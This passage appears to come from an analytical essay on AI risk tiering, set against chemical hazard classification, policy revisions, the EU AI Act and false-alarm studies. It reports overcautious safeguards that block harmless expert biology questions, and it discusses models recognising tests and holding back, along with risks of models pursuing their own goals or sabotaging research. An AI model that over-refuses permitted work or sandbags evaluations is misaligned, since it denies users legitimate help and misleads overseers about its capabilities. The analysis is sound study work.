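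Anthropic had good reason to change the old wording, which was too broad if read literally. The new version is also stricter in one respect. It compares a team using the model with a team that has only the best AI of 2023, so a developer can't argue that a new model adds nothing dangerous because last year's model was just as helpful.

Mowshowitz thinks the new threshold is reasonable as the main scenario but worries about ignoring every other way a model could help. Mowshowitz also complains more broadly that companies take their thresholds seriously but don't apply them literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Mowshowitz expects the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, the company would probably act as though the model had crossed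 it.

That may produce sensible decisions, and Mowshowitz thinks it mostly has. But it also removes much of the point of writing a threshold in advance, which is to bind the company when it badly wants to release something. Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since nobody would dare to write a strict rule that could never be relaxed. But the bar for relaxing a rule should be much higher when a decision is pending. The May 2026 revision is uncomfortable by that standard, because Anthropic soon applied the new wording to Claude Mythos 5, its closest case so far.

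The procedure for changing the policy does little to prevent this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore see every revision, but they aren't guaranteed a chance to comment beforehand.

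### A verdict corrected six months later

The August Risk Report also corrected an earlier one. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk that its models would contribute to chemical or biological attacks as "very low". It now thinks the rating should have been "low", because some of its safeguards had not been running.

Outside contractors test Anthropic's models and rate their answers on special platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not cover those platforms. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

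Anthropic later had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of those, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from authorised attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company worried most that it might have other gaps of the same kind.

The period began in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the company had chosen and announced the higher tier while a large group of people was using the models without one of that tier's main protections. A tier can be right for a model and still mislead readers about how well the model is protected. No capability test could have revealed the missing protection, which Anthropic found only by checking its own systems.

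The company also raised its rating for a different danger from "very low" to "low". This was the risk that a model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of its own. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but some incidents in cyber security tests had made it less certain. Senior staff disagreed about the change. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but notes that nobody seems to have strictly defined these words. An outsider can see that the rating went up but can't work out what evidence would have moved it further.

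### Who can object?

Anthropic staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, an outside body checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Outside experts sometimes review a developer's risk assessment. METR reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on its earlier work on the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Anthropic had shown METR five passages removed from the public version of that report and a draft of its internal review, and had answered more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so its changes are easier to follow than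 those between Anthropic's own reports usually are.

Such reviews are mostly voluntary. The policy requires one only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that an outside reader couldn't judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the AI research threshold. In November 2026 the company found that it had met this threshold on the basis of future models, but doubted that any current model had. Under a literal reading of the policy, that finding does not trigger a compulsory review. Anthropic may well read its rule more broadly, but it should be clearer whether a finding this important requires a review.

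The Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to demand a review since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers. It had not demanded one by the time of the August report. Mowshowitz would like it to do so next time, at the very least.

Reviewers may publish their disagreements, as long as they protect confidential information, but they can't change a rating or a safeguard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. The board and the Trust must also approve if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger.

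### Holding a model back

In 2026 developers also responded to doubt by delaying or withholding models. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had placed ChatGPT agent below even the High level for cyber attacks.

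Anthropic disclosed in August that it was using an unreleased model, Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The company had no plans to release Model 2 externally, though it didn't say that safety was the reason. It was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

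A pause like this can protect the public better than a change of tier, especially when nobody has written the safeguards for the next tier. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy had made explicit that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it to. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it chooses, and critics have no agreed test to hold it to unless it states what would justify resuming.

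Delaying a model's release also does not restrict its use inside the company. The company was already using Model 2, so pausing general release would not by itself have limited the risk of such a model sabotaging research or speeding it up dangerously.

### Classification under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to giving AI an official classification. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning roughly that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider then has extra duties, including testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

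The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Engineers can estimate this figure before any testing. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens of training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is just under the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

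Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that, despite meeting the condition, the model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the class. The burden of proof is on the provider, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy put it on staff who wanted to keep the lower tier, but under the Act the Commission, which is outside the company, judges the proof.

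Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. Better algorithms can make a small model as capable as an older large one, so a fixed limit will miss some dangerous models unless somebody updates it. The Commission can amend the limit, and it can designate a model below the limit on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Developers can use their right to rebut when a model trained with a great deal of computing power turns out to be unremarkable.

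A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission doesn't have to reopen the case. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. That wait is short compared with the four or five years it can take to change a chemical's harmonised classification.

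As adopted, the article gives this right to providers of models that the Commission has designated, but not expressly to providers whose models crossed the computing limit and who failed to rebut the presumption. This looks like a gap, because those providers may also obtain better evidence later.

The AI Act still leaves most of the tiering to companies. Its systemic-risk class has no separate levels for, say, helping a novice with a known pathogen and helping an expert team design a new one. A model can be in the class for years while its developer changes the thresholds that determine which safeguards it gets. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills in some of the detail, and GovAI notes that developers are expected to produce safety and security reports under it.

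### What state laws leave to developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act emphasize disclosure more. According to Anthropic, both laws require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on those risks, according to GovAI. Each developer still writes its own framework, including the thresholds that matter most for a model's tier.

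Anthropic meets these legal duties through a separate compliance framework. This keeps its voluntary policy focused on the dangers it considers most serious, but readers must compare two sets of documents to learn which promises are enforceable. A duty to publish makes it easier to notice when a company moves a threshold, but does not by itself give anyone the power to reverse the change.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, whose access is meant to resemble an employee's. They should be able to see evidence that the company removes from its public reports, but the company could still overrule them unless the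 law also gave someone the power to act on their findings.

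## How often are precautionary classifications wrong, and what do the errors cost?

Whoever picks a model's tier, whether a developer or an outside evaluator with the power to overrule one, has to compare the cost of extra safeguards with the harm they might prevent. The higher tier is worth its cost when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *H* now stands for the harm the safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* is what the safeguards cost. If *C* is 1 and *H* is 50, in whatever unit, the break-even probability is 1/50, or 2%. A developer that puts the probability at 3% should apply the safeguards, even though it expects them to be unnecessary 97 times out of 100.

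With these numbers, a developer could make the right decision every time and still be wrong about the capability in the great majority of cases, so a false alarm doesn't show that the decision was bad. Counting false alarms is useful mainly for checking whether *p* and *C* were roughly what people had assumed.

### What a test is worth

A test has value only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the developer in this example starts with a 10% estimate that the capability is present. Without more evidence, it applies the safeguards at a cost of 1. With a perfect test, it would apply them only when the capability was present, which would reduce the expected cost to 0.1, so the test would be worth 0.9.

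Real tests sometimes miss capabilities that are present, so the table varies the detection rate while holding the false alarm rate at 5%.

| Chance of detecting a real capability | Probability of the capability after a reassuring result | Better tier after that result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 7.0% | Higher | 0 |
| 84% | 1.8% | Lower | 0.07 |
| 95% | 0.6% | Lower | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.1% | Lower | 0.81 |

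The eight-week laboratory trial of novices had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A test that weak is worth nothing to this developer, which would keep the safeguards whatever the result. At 84% power, a reassuring result barely justifies the lower tier, because the remaining risk offsets nearly all the savings. Raising power from 84% to 95% makes the test more than eight times as valuable. The developer should pay no more than the test's value, including the cost of any delay, so a strong study can be a better purchase than a weak one even if it is more expensive.

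### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows *p* for a new model, and estimates of 0.5% and 8% would lead to opposite decisions. *H* is nearly as hard to estimate because it covers only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If an attacker could get the same help from another company's model, or could easily break the safeguards, *H* is smaller than the damage an attack would do.

The rule also treats the choice as final. A developer can remove a needless safeguard later, but it can't recall stolen weights or undo an attack, which is a reason to start with the stricter tier. However, precaution can also do irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies waiting for a drug that the safeguards delayed.

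The rule also leaves out who gains and who loses. The developer pays for computing and earns the revenue, biologists have some of their questions blocked, and the general public bears most of the risk of an attack. Adding these gains and losses into a single total hides a conflict between the groups.

A chapter on risk assessment from the US National Academies discusses a similar scheme by an analyst named Page, in which substances either cause cancer or don't, and every mistake is a false positive or a false negative. The chapter describes the scheme as useful for showing why the consequences of the two errors should be balanced, but notes that real problems are seldom this clear-cut. It also lists assumptions behind the idea that caution protects people. Two of them can easily fail: that caution has no significant opportunity costs, and that removing a hazard creates no significant new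 risks.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have long argued that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. The most systematic check of this claim is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. It builds on a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

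The researchers collected 88 cases that had been called false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if authorities had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. For that evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at reviews by national bodies, and then at the scientific literature.

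Their published list gives a verdict on each case, and the totals are as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

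Some of the critics' favourite examples of false alarms hold up poorly under this scrutiny. A US government assessment in 1996 found that acid rain had damaged sensitive high-altitude spruce and fir forests, though two books had dismissed it as little or no threat to American forests. It also seems unreasonable to call the concern over nitrites in bacon a false alarm. Nitrites can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism. Instead of banning them, US officials required producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the harmful reaction. Within about 20 years, residual nitrite in cured meat had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level.

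Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but four in 88 is not an error rate. The 88 cases are a list of complaints, most of them supplied by a few critics, not a random sample of all precautionary decisions. A company that quietly dropped a harmless ingredient because of a warning label would probably never appear on such a list.

The unresolved cases matter even more. Excluding the unregulated alarms, the trade-offs and the narrow definitions leaves 64 cases, of which 28 are real risks, 4 are false alarms and 32 are undecided. The false alarm rate would be 6% if all the undecided risks turned out to be real, and 56% if none did. We can't tell from the data where in that range the true rate lies.

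The standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to find. Confirming one requires high confidence that a risk is absent, which scientists can rarely establish. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. A strict standard is reasonable before declaring a substance safe, but it's a poor way to estimate how often regulators are wrong, because it doesn't count doubtful cases as false alarms.

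Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought it was an excellent idea to test the precautionary principle on past cases, but objected that the original article classified many highly uncertain risks as "real". For example, the researchers treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. According to Cox, such criteria can classify even nonexistent risks as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

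The published list partly supports this objection. Its real risks include benzene in Perrier water and monosodium glutamate, which are much weaker examples than asbestos in schools. Hansen and Tickner concede that their categories are somewhat subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try. Their more modest finding, that many famous "false alarms" were not false alarms, holds up fairly well against Cox's criticism.

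### The four that were false

Only the saccharin case closely resembles a chemical classification. In 1977 US authorities required a warning label on the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. They dropped the requirement after scientists concluded that the mechanism doesn't apply to people. In another case, the US Department of Agriculture had more maize planted in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to be as devastating as the year before. In a third, regulators were slow to approve food irradiation after animal studies that later reviews overruled. Hansen and Tickner call this a false alarm only for consumers' health, because they found no similar evidence on workers' safety.

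The fourth false alarm was much more expensive. In early 1976 a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a planned cost of $135 million. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme in December. By then officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people.

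Under the decision rule, this failure looks more defensible. Flu pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If a vaccine could have prevented all the damage of a similar pandemic, spending $135 million made sense at any probability above about 2–3.5%. If it could have prevented half, the threshold was about 4–7%. Lawsuits and settlements raised the total to roughly $225 million, which would still have been worth spending to insure against a one-in-ten risk. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew.

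They are more critical of how officials made it. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes record no real discussion of this, though a few committee members reportedly considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. Stockpiling would have largely protected people from the worst side effects of a false alarm, but it would have slowed the response to a real pandemic. The same approach is more practical for AI developers, who can switch on a finished filter much faster than a government can vaccinate 200 million people, although switching it on after a theft would not help.

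### Acting too late

The European Environment Agency's first report on too little precaution covered 14 cases in which governments ignored warnings about hazards, with considerable harm to health or the environment, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The report's editors had also asked industry for examples of needless precaution to include, but received none they thought suitable.

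These histories show that delay can do great harm, but they can't show that it is more common than overreaction, because the agency chose them as cases of delay. When Hansen and Tickner write that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, they are comparing two lists compiled in different ways.

They do offer reasons to expect more missed dangers. An agency that acknowledges a problem has to act on it, and may then be accused of causing hysteria. Companies often carry out the risk assessments for technologies they have an interest in. Assessors also tend to treat unidentified risks as zero, which is an unwritten, lenient default.

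A footnote in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* recalls the first report's view that the absence of political will seemed to matter more than the availability of trusted information. Where that was true, as it often was, better tests would not have helped much. A default that required action after a certain date might have helped, because officials would then have needed a reason to do nothing.

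### What the safeguards cost

Two kinds of error are easy to confuse when AI developers apply a higher tier. A *wrong tier* is one assigned to a model that lacks the dangerous capability, while a *wrong block* occurs when a safeguard stops a harmless question. Safeguards can block thousands of harmless questions even when the model belongs in its tier, so a count of wrong blocks measures how much harmless use the tier prevents, not whether the tier was right.

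Extra computing is probably the easiest cost to bear. When Anthropic launched its ASL-3 classifiers, it described the extra processing they required as "moderate" and said it was "inevitable" that they would wrongly block some requests.

Those blocks are much more common for expert questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the research behind Anthropic's filters, reports that early versions wrongly flagged 1.50% of harmless chemistry questions in a general exam set but 26.05% of those in a graduate-level set. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes at the same level of protection. Still, the pattern makes sense, because expert questions look more like the dangerous ones.

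A low average rate can hide errors concentrated in one group of users. At Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its broad safeguards, which covered chemistry and cyber security as well as biology, diverted questions in fewer than 5% of sessions. If 2% of sessions belong to working biologists, the safeguards could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

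Anthropic chose broad blocking to avoid delaying the model's release. In August it estimated that waiting for more precise filters would have held the model back for everyone by "weeks or months". In effect, biologists went without a model they could use for their work so that other people could have it sooner. The August update cut diverted biology requests by about 85%, but it mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

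Researchers without access may have missed a substantial benefit. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, had helped its own protein designers do parts of their work about ten times as fast, and that nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates for drug design. Candidates still need much more work to become medicines, and the company was describing its own product. Still, if the claim is even roughly right, a few months without the model is a real loss to a laboratory that could have used it.

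Access for vetted researchers came slowly. In June Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers "in the coming weeks". It later announced that it had enrolled its first participants and was setting up a programme with the US government, while continuing to limit other biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models. Researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and small laboratories without such an agreement are still subject to those safeguards.

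Precaution also reduces privacy. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' data, so that it can detect attacks spread across many requests and find requests it blocked by mistake.

### Measuring wrong blocks

Outside measurements are few and small. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test from September 2026, in which a researcher and a colleague asked six models about a way of breaking open human cells in a patient's sample, which makes it easier to find the DNA of whatever is infecting the patient. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five answered. The colleague, a molecular biologist who had written the question, gave Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. The best answers from two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, got 85%, and one of those answers cost five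 cents.

This was one question with one judge, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude refuses. The researcher's complaint about consistency is more informative. In the same week that an earlier Opus model refused test questions about the structure of DNA, it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. A safeguard this inconsistent burdens users without reliably providing the protection meant to justify that burden.

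The comparison is also relevant to *H*. If an open-weight model answers the question equally well, the refusal delays the researcher by only a few minutes, but it would delay an attacker no longer than that. One harmless question can't show that open models would help equally with a weapon, but a developer should still estimate how much protection its safeguards add when other models are available.

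*BioFirewall*, a paper on screening biological designs, has the clearest figures. Its researchers gave Claude models sequences to screen, some for toxins and some harmless, and recorded how often each model refused to engage. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports these rates:

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
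| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Haiku refused none of the sequences, toxic or harmless. Sonnet refused slightly more toxins than Opus but nearly six times as many harmless sequences. A developer with a poor filter may therefore be refusing several times as many harmless requests as necessary for about the same protection.

Even at Opus's rate, most blocks in ordinary use would be wrong. At these rates, if one request in 10,000 were dangerous, the model would refuse about 860 harmless requests for every dangerous one. That could still be worthwhile if the dangerous request might contribute to an epidemic.

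### Why nobody has counted the wrong tiers

Nobody has compiled a record of false alarms in AI tiering, not even one as imperfect as the list of 88 alleged false alarms. By Hansen and Tickner's standard, almost every precautionary AI designation so far would fall under "the jury is still out". Anthropic, for example, has never announced whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

Successful safeguards also make it harder to tell whether a model was classified correctly. If nobody uses a protected model to make a weapon, the model may have been unable to help, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Chemists can at least keep testing a substance after labelling it and compare workers who inhaled it with those who didn't.

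Reading the blocked conversations doesn't reliably show whether users meant harm, either. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that might be concerning, but couldn't be certain whether the people behind them meant harm. The users in its published case studies were working scientists. One wanted help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus could spread more easily and evade immunity. The users had also got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, which is suspicious, but people in blocked countries might do the same just to get access. Outsiders, who don't have the full text of the conversations, are even less able to classify these cases than the company is.

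Users can help count wrong blocks only if they know about them. At launch, Fable 5 limited some requests about developing AI, an estimated 0.03% of traffic, without telling users. After complaints, Anthropic apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and agreed to make the limits visible, according to Fortune (2026). These limits didn't concern biology, but a hidden safeguard in any field leaves users thinking the model is bad at the task, and that harm would not appear in any figures.

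### Is precaution cheap?

Hansen and Tickner argue that regulators can catch a false alarm quickly, that it tends to affect few people, and that it can even do some good. The warnings about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners, and the swine flu programme left the United States with a national disease surveillance system and a better understanding of Guillain-Barré syndrome. They also accuse some industries of deliberately creating doubt about real hazards and then complaining of over-regulation.

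Critics of the precautionary principle argue that it stifles innovation and sacrifices the health and economic benefits of whatever it restricts. Pointing to the side benefits of a false alarm is a weak answer, because a government can pay for disease surveillance without first vaccinating 40 million people. Over-regulation can also take years to correct. Titanium dioxide kept its cancer label for almost four years, most of that time after a court had ruled against the label.

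The better argument that precaution does little harm is that people often have substitutes. People who gave up saccharin had other sweeteners, and good hygiene could prevent much of the foodborne illness that irradiation would prevent. Similarly, passing a question to a slightly weaker model works well for a student who wants to understand an enzyme, but badly for someone designing a drug who needs the stronger model's extra ability. The same tier can therefore have almost no effect on most users but seriously hinder a few thousand scientists, so conflicting accounts of its effects can both be accurate.

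Precaution may also make people take warnings less seriously, as needless cancer labels would. A biologist whose question about basic DNA structure triggers a biosecurity warning will dismiss the next one. Biologists can also switch from Claude to a downloaded model. Anthropic monitors only the questions people ask Claude, so it sees less real biology work each time a researcher switches.

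## Where does the comparison between chemicals and AI models fail?

The histories of saccharin and titanium dioxide are useful to AI developers only if models resemble chemicals in relevant ways, and few people have examined whether they do. Researchers seeking precedents for AI regulation mostly turn to nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, judging by the work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The eight fields covered in Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* include medicines and nanoscience but not ordinary industrial chemicals.

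### Who has made the comparison

In *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Dodds (2020) suggested borrowing from REACH, the EU law that makes companies supply toxicity data. Companies would register AI systems for uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, test them by agreed methods, and share data and costs, much as chemical firms share animal tests. Dodds called this a thought experiment and acknowledged it might suit only systems with similar data needs. The proposal also focuses on producing evidence, so it offers little help to a developer who has plenty of evidence and still can't choose a tier.

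A later essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, compares AI to PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Around 1961, DuPont toxicologists linked PFAS to enlarged livers in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals spread into food packaging and drinking water.

The essay's best argument is about default assumptions. US regulators have long assumed that any dose of radiation adds a proportional risk of cancer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to reconsider that assumption, without citing new evidence. Suppose a dose of 100 units gives cancer to one person in 100. Giving one unit to each of ten million people would then cause 1,000 cancers if risk is proportional to dose, and none if small doses are harmless. The choice of assumption largely determines the answer, as it does when someone must decide what to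 assume about an AI model whose tests are inconclusive.

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (*AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, 2024) searched US federal agencies for useful case studies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scored almost twice as high as the next agency, and experts interviewed for the study cited its rules on possible carcinogens as examples of handling very uncertain risks. The scores are crude because three of the five measures count words in regulations. The researchers offered them as a guide to further study, not as an endorsement.

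Carpenter and Ezell (2024) make the most careful case for doubt in *An FDA for AI?*, though they compare AI with medicines rather than chemicals. Drug regulators require tests and can then keep a product off the market. This works because a drug is an identifiable product with measurable risks, and regulators can observe the tests and enforce the rules. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI models meet these conditions yet, but think they might in time. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic, on the grounds that developers build models in a standard sequence that suits approval and that few companies can afford to build dangerous ones.

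Some of Carpenter and Ezell's objections matter less for chemical classification, because the CLP Regulation doesn't give regulators a veto over sales. A supplier can sell a known carcinogen with the right label unless another law forbids it. But whoever classifies a product still has to identify it and measure its dangers, so their objections on those points apply in full.

### A product that keeps changing

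Benzene has the same properties wherever it is, while a model's abilities change when someone fine-tunes it, gives it tools or writes better prompts. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Evidence is also harder to pool, because people who used a model may have used different versions with different software around them, whereas patients who took a drug all took the same molecule.

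The best reply is that suppliers rarely sell pure molecules, and a product's hazard depends on what is mixed into it, its impurities and how finely it is powdered. Under CLP, a firm that blends a substance into a new product has to classify that product. Test methods can also be updated as technology changes. In 2013 the OECD adopted a recommendation on testing manufactured nanomaterials, and it has increasingly adapted its guidance to them.

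Suppliers can often calculate a mixture's acute toxicity from its ingredients, but nobody has a similar formula for what a model can do with its tools. Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 11% of its attempts (0.8<sup>10</sup>). A fairly modest addition, software that catches half of the model's mistakes, raises that to about 35% (0.9<sup>10</sup>). A developer that tested only the bare model would miss this threefold improvement.

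Those who modify a model may also struggle to classify the result. A firm that blends hazardous chemicals receives a safety data sheet for each one, but companies that deploy another developer's model often lack both the expertise to test it and access to the developer's information. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large developers instead of particular models. That would make the legal definition of a model less important, but someone would still have to decide which safeguards each model gets. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem more directly by proposing that developers assign a tier repeatedly, at set points from before training until after release.

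### Harm that depends on intent

Acid burns anyone who touches it, regardless of intent, but much of the danger from a model with knowledge of virology comes from the few people who would misuse it. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a post on a personal website, concludes that AI developers can learn a lot from drug regulation about detecting unintended harm but must look elsewhere for ways to prevent deliberate abuse.

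Other parts of chemical law could also offer lessons for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows limited uses of the chemicals, such as medicine and research, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains. It also sorts chemicals into schedules by risk, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents as a lesson for AI. Inspectors monitor ingredients and factories that also have civilian uses. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), this works even where harmful uses are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. The Future of Life Institute has proposed AI tiers partly modelled on the five US drug schedules, which rank drugs largely by their potential for abuse.

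These systems control who may have a known substance. They are less useful for classifying an unfamiliar substance on little evidence, which CLP does well. An AI developer would need elements of both.

Unlike the gloves that protect a worker from a solvent, a model's filters also have to withstand people who constantly try to get past them. These attackers adapt, so safeguards that were adequate may not be a few months later. Caputo and colleagues therefore want tiers to reflect who might use a model and in what circumstances, as well as what it can do.

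An assessment of an AI model can leave users out. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark that grades hazardous content in a model's answers and does not try to assess the risk of actual harm. A capability threshold can't leave users out completely, because "significant help to a science graduate" describes a user.

### A subject that can recognise a test

A chemical can't respond to being tested, but a model may recognise a test and hold back.

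People running chemical tests have sometimes falsified the results. *35 Years of GLP in Germany* reports that in the 1970s US inspectors found laboratories had replaced dead animals without recording it and had altered data to match their final reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with rules on good laboratory practice. Record-keeping and inspections can expose this kind of fraud because it tends to leave inconsistencies in the files. But when an AI model holds back during a test, the score can be misleading even if the testers are honest and their records are perfect.

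This matters most when a developer relies on repeated tests. Suppose the developer initially estimates a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and each test misses a real capability 5% of the time and never gives a false alarm. One clean result lowers the estimate to about 0.6%, and three independent clean results lower it to about 1 in 72,000.

Now suppose that a capable model has a 10% chance of holding back on every test. One clean result lowers the estimate to 1.6% and three lower it to 1.1%, but further clean results hardly change it. A developer that requires an estimate below 1% before choosing the lower tier can't reach it by repeating such tests. It needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Carpenter and Ezell mention methods of studying a model's internal workings, but in 2024 they considered it an open question how much these could reveal about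 large models.

### Agreed tests

Toxicologists often agree on how to run a test even when they disagree about what the result means. Under the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), participating countries must accept each other's safety tests if the laboratory followed the agreed methods and good laboratory practice, but each country still interprets the results itself. All 38 OECD members and seven other countries take part, and the OECD's *Testing of chemicals* estimates that the system saves about €309 million a year.

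| | Chemicals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | More than 160 internationally agreed methods | Mostly chosen by each developer |
| Conduct of tests | Written study plan, preserved raw data, and quality checks by people outside the study | No common rules |
| Results from elsewhere | 45 countries must accept them | No similar agreement |
| Meaning of a result | Criteria in law, which authorities may apply differently | Thresholds that developers write and can change |

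Good laboratory practice also distinguishes intended changes to a study plan from unintended departures after the study has started. ChatGPT agent's sudden switch to short answers during SecureBio's tests would be an unintended departure, and a laboratory following the rules would have to record it.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes existing AI standards as "almost exclusively process-based" and notes that no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rates are acceptable for high-risk AI. Caputo and colleagues found that different organisations' approaches to risk tiers were sometimes incompatible.

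Part of the gap is a matter of age. The FDA proposed its laboratory rules in 1976, they took effect in 1979, and the OECD adopted its own principles in 1981. AI developers and governments could probably agree on similar record-keeping as quickly.

Agreeing on the tests themselves will be harder. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the outcome a clinical trial should measure. Publishing an AI test can also make it less reliable, because the questions may end up in the next model's training data, whereas publishing a method for testing chemicals on rats doesn't change how later rats respond. AI standards may therefore have to specify how testers write, run and report a test while keeping the questions secret.

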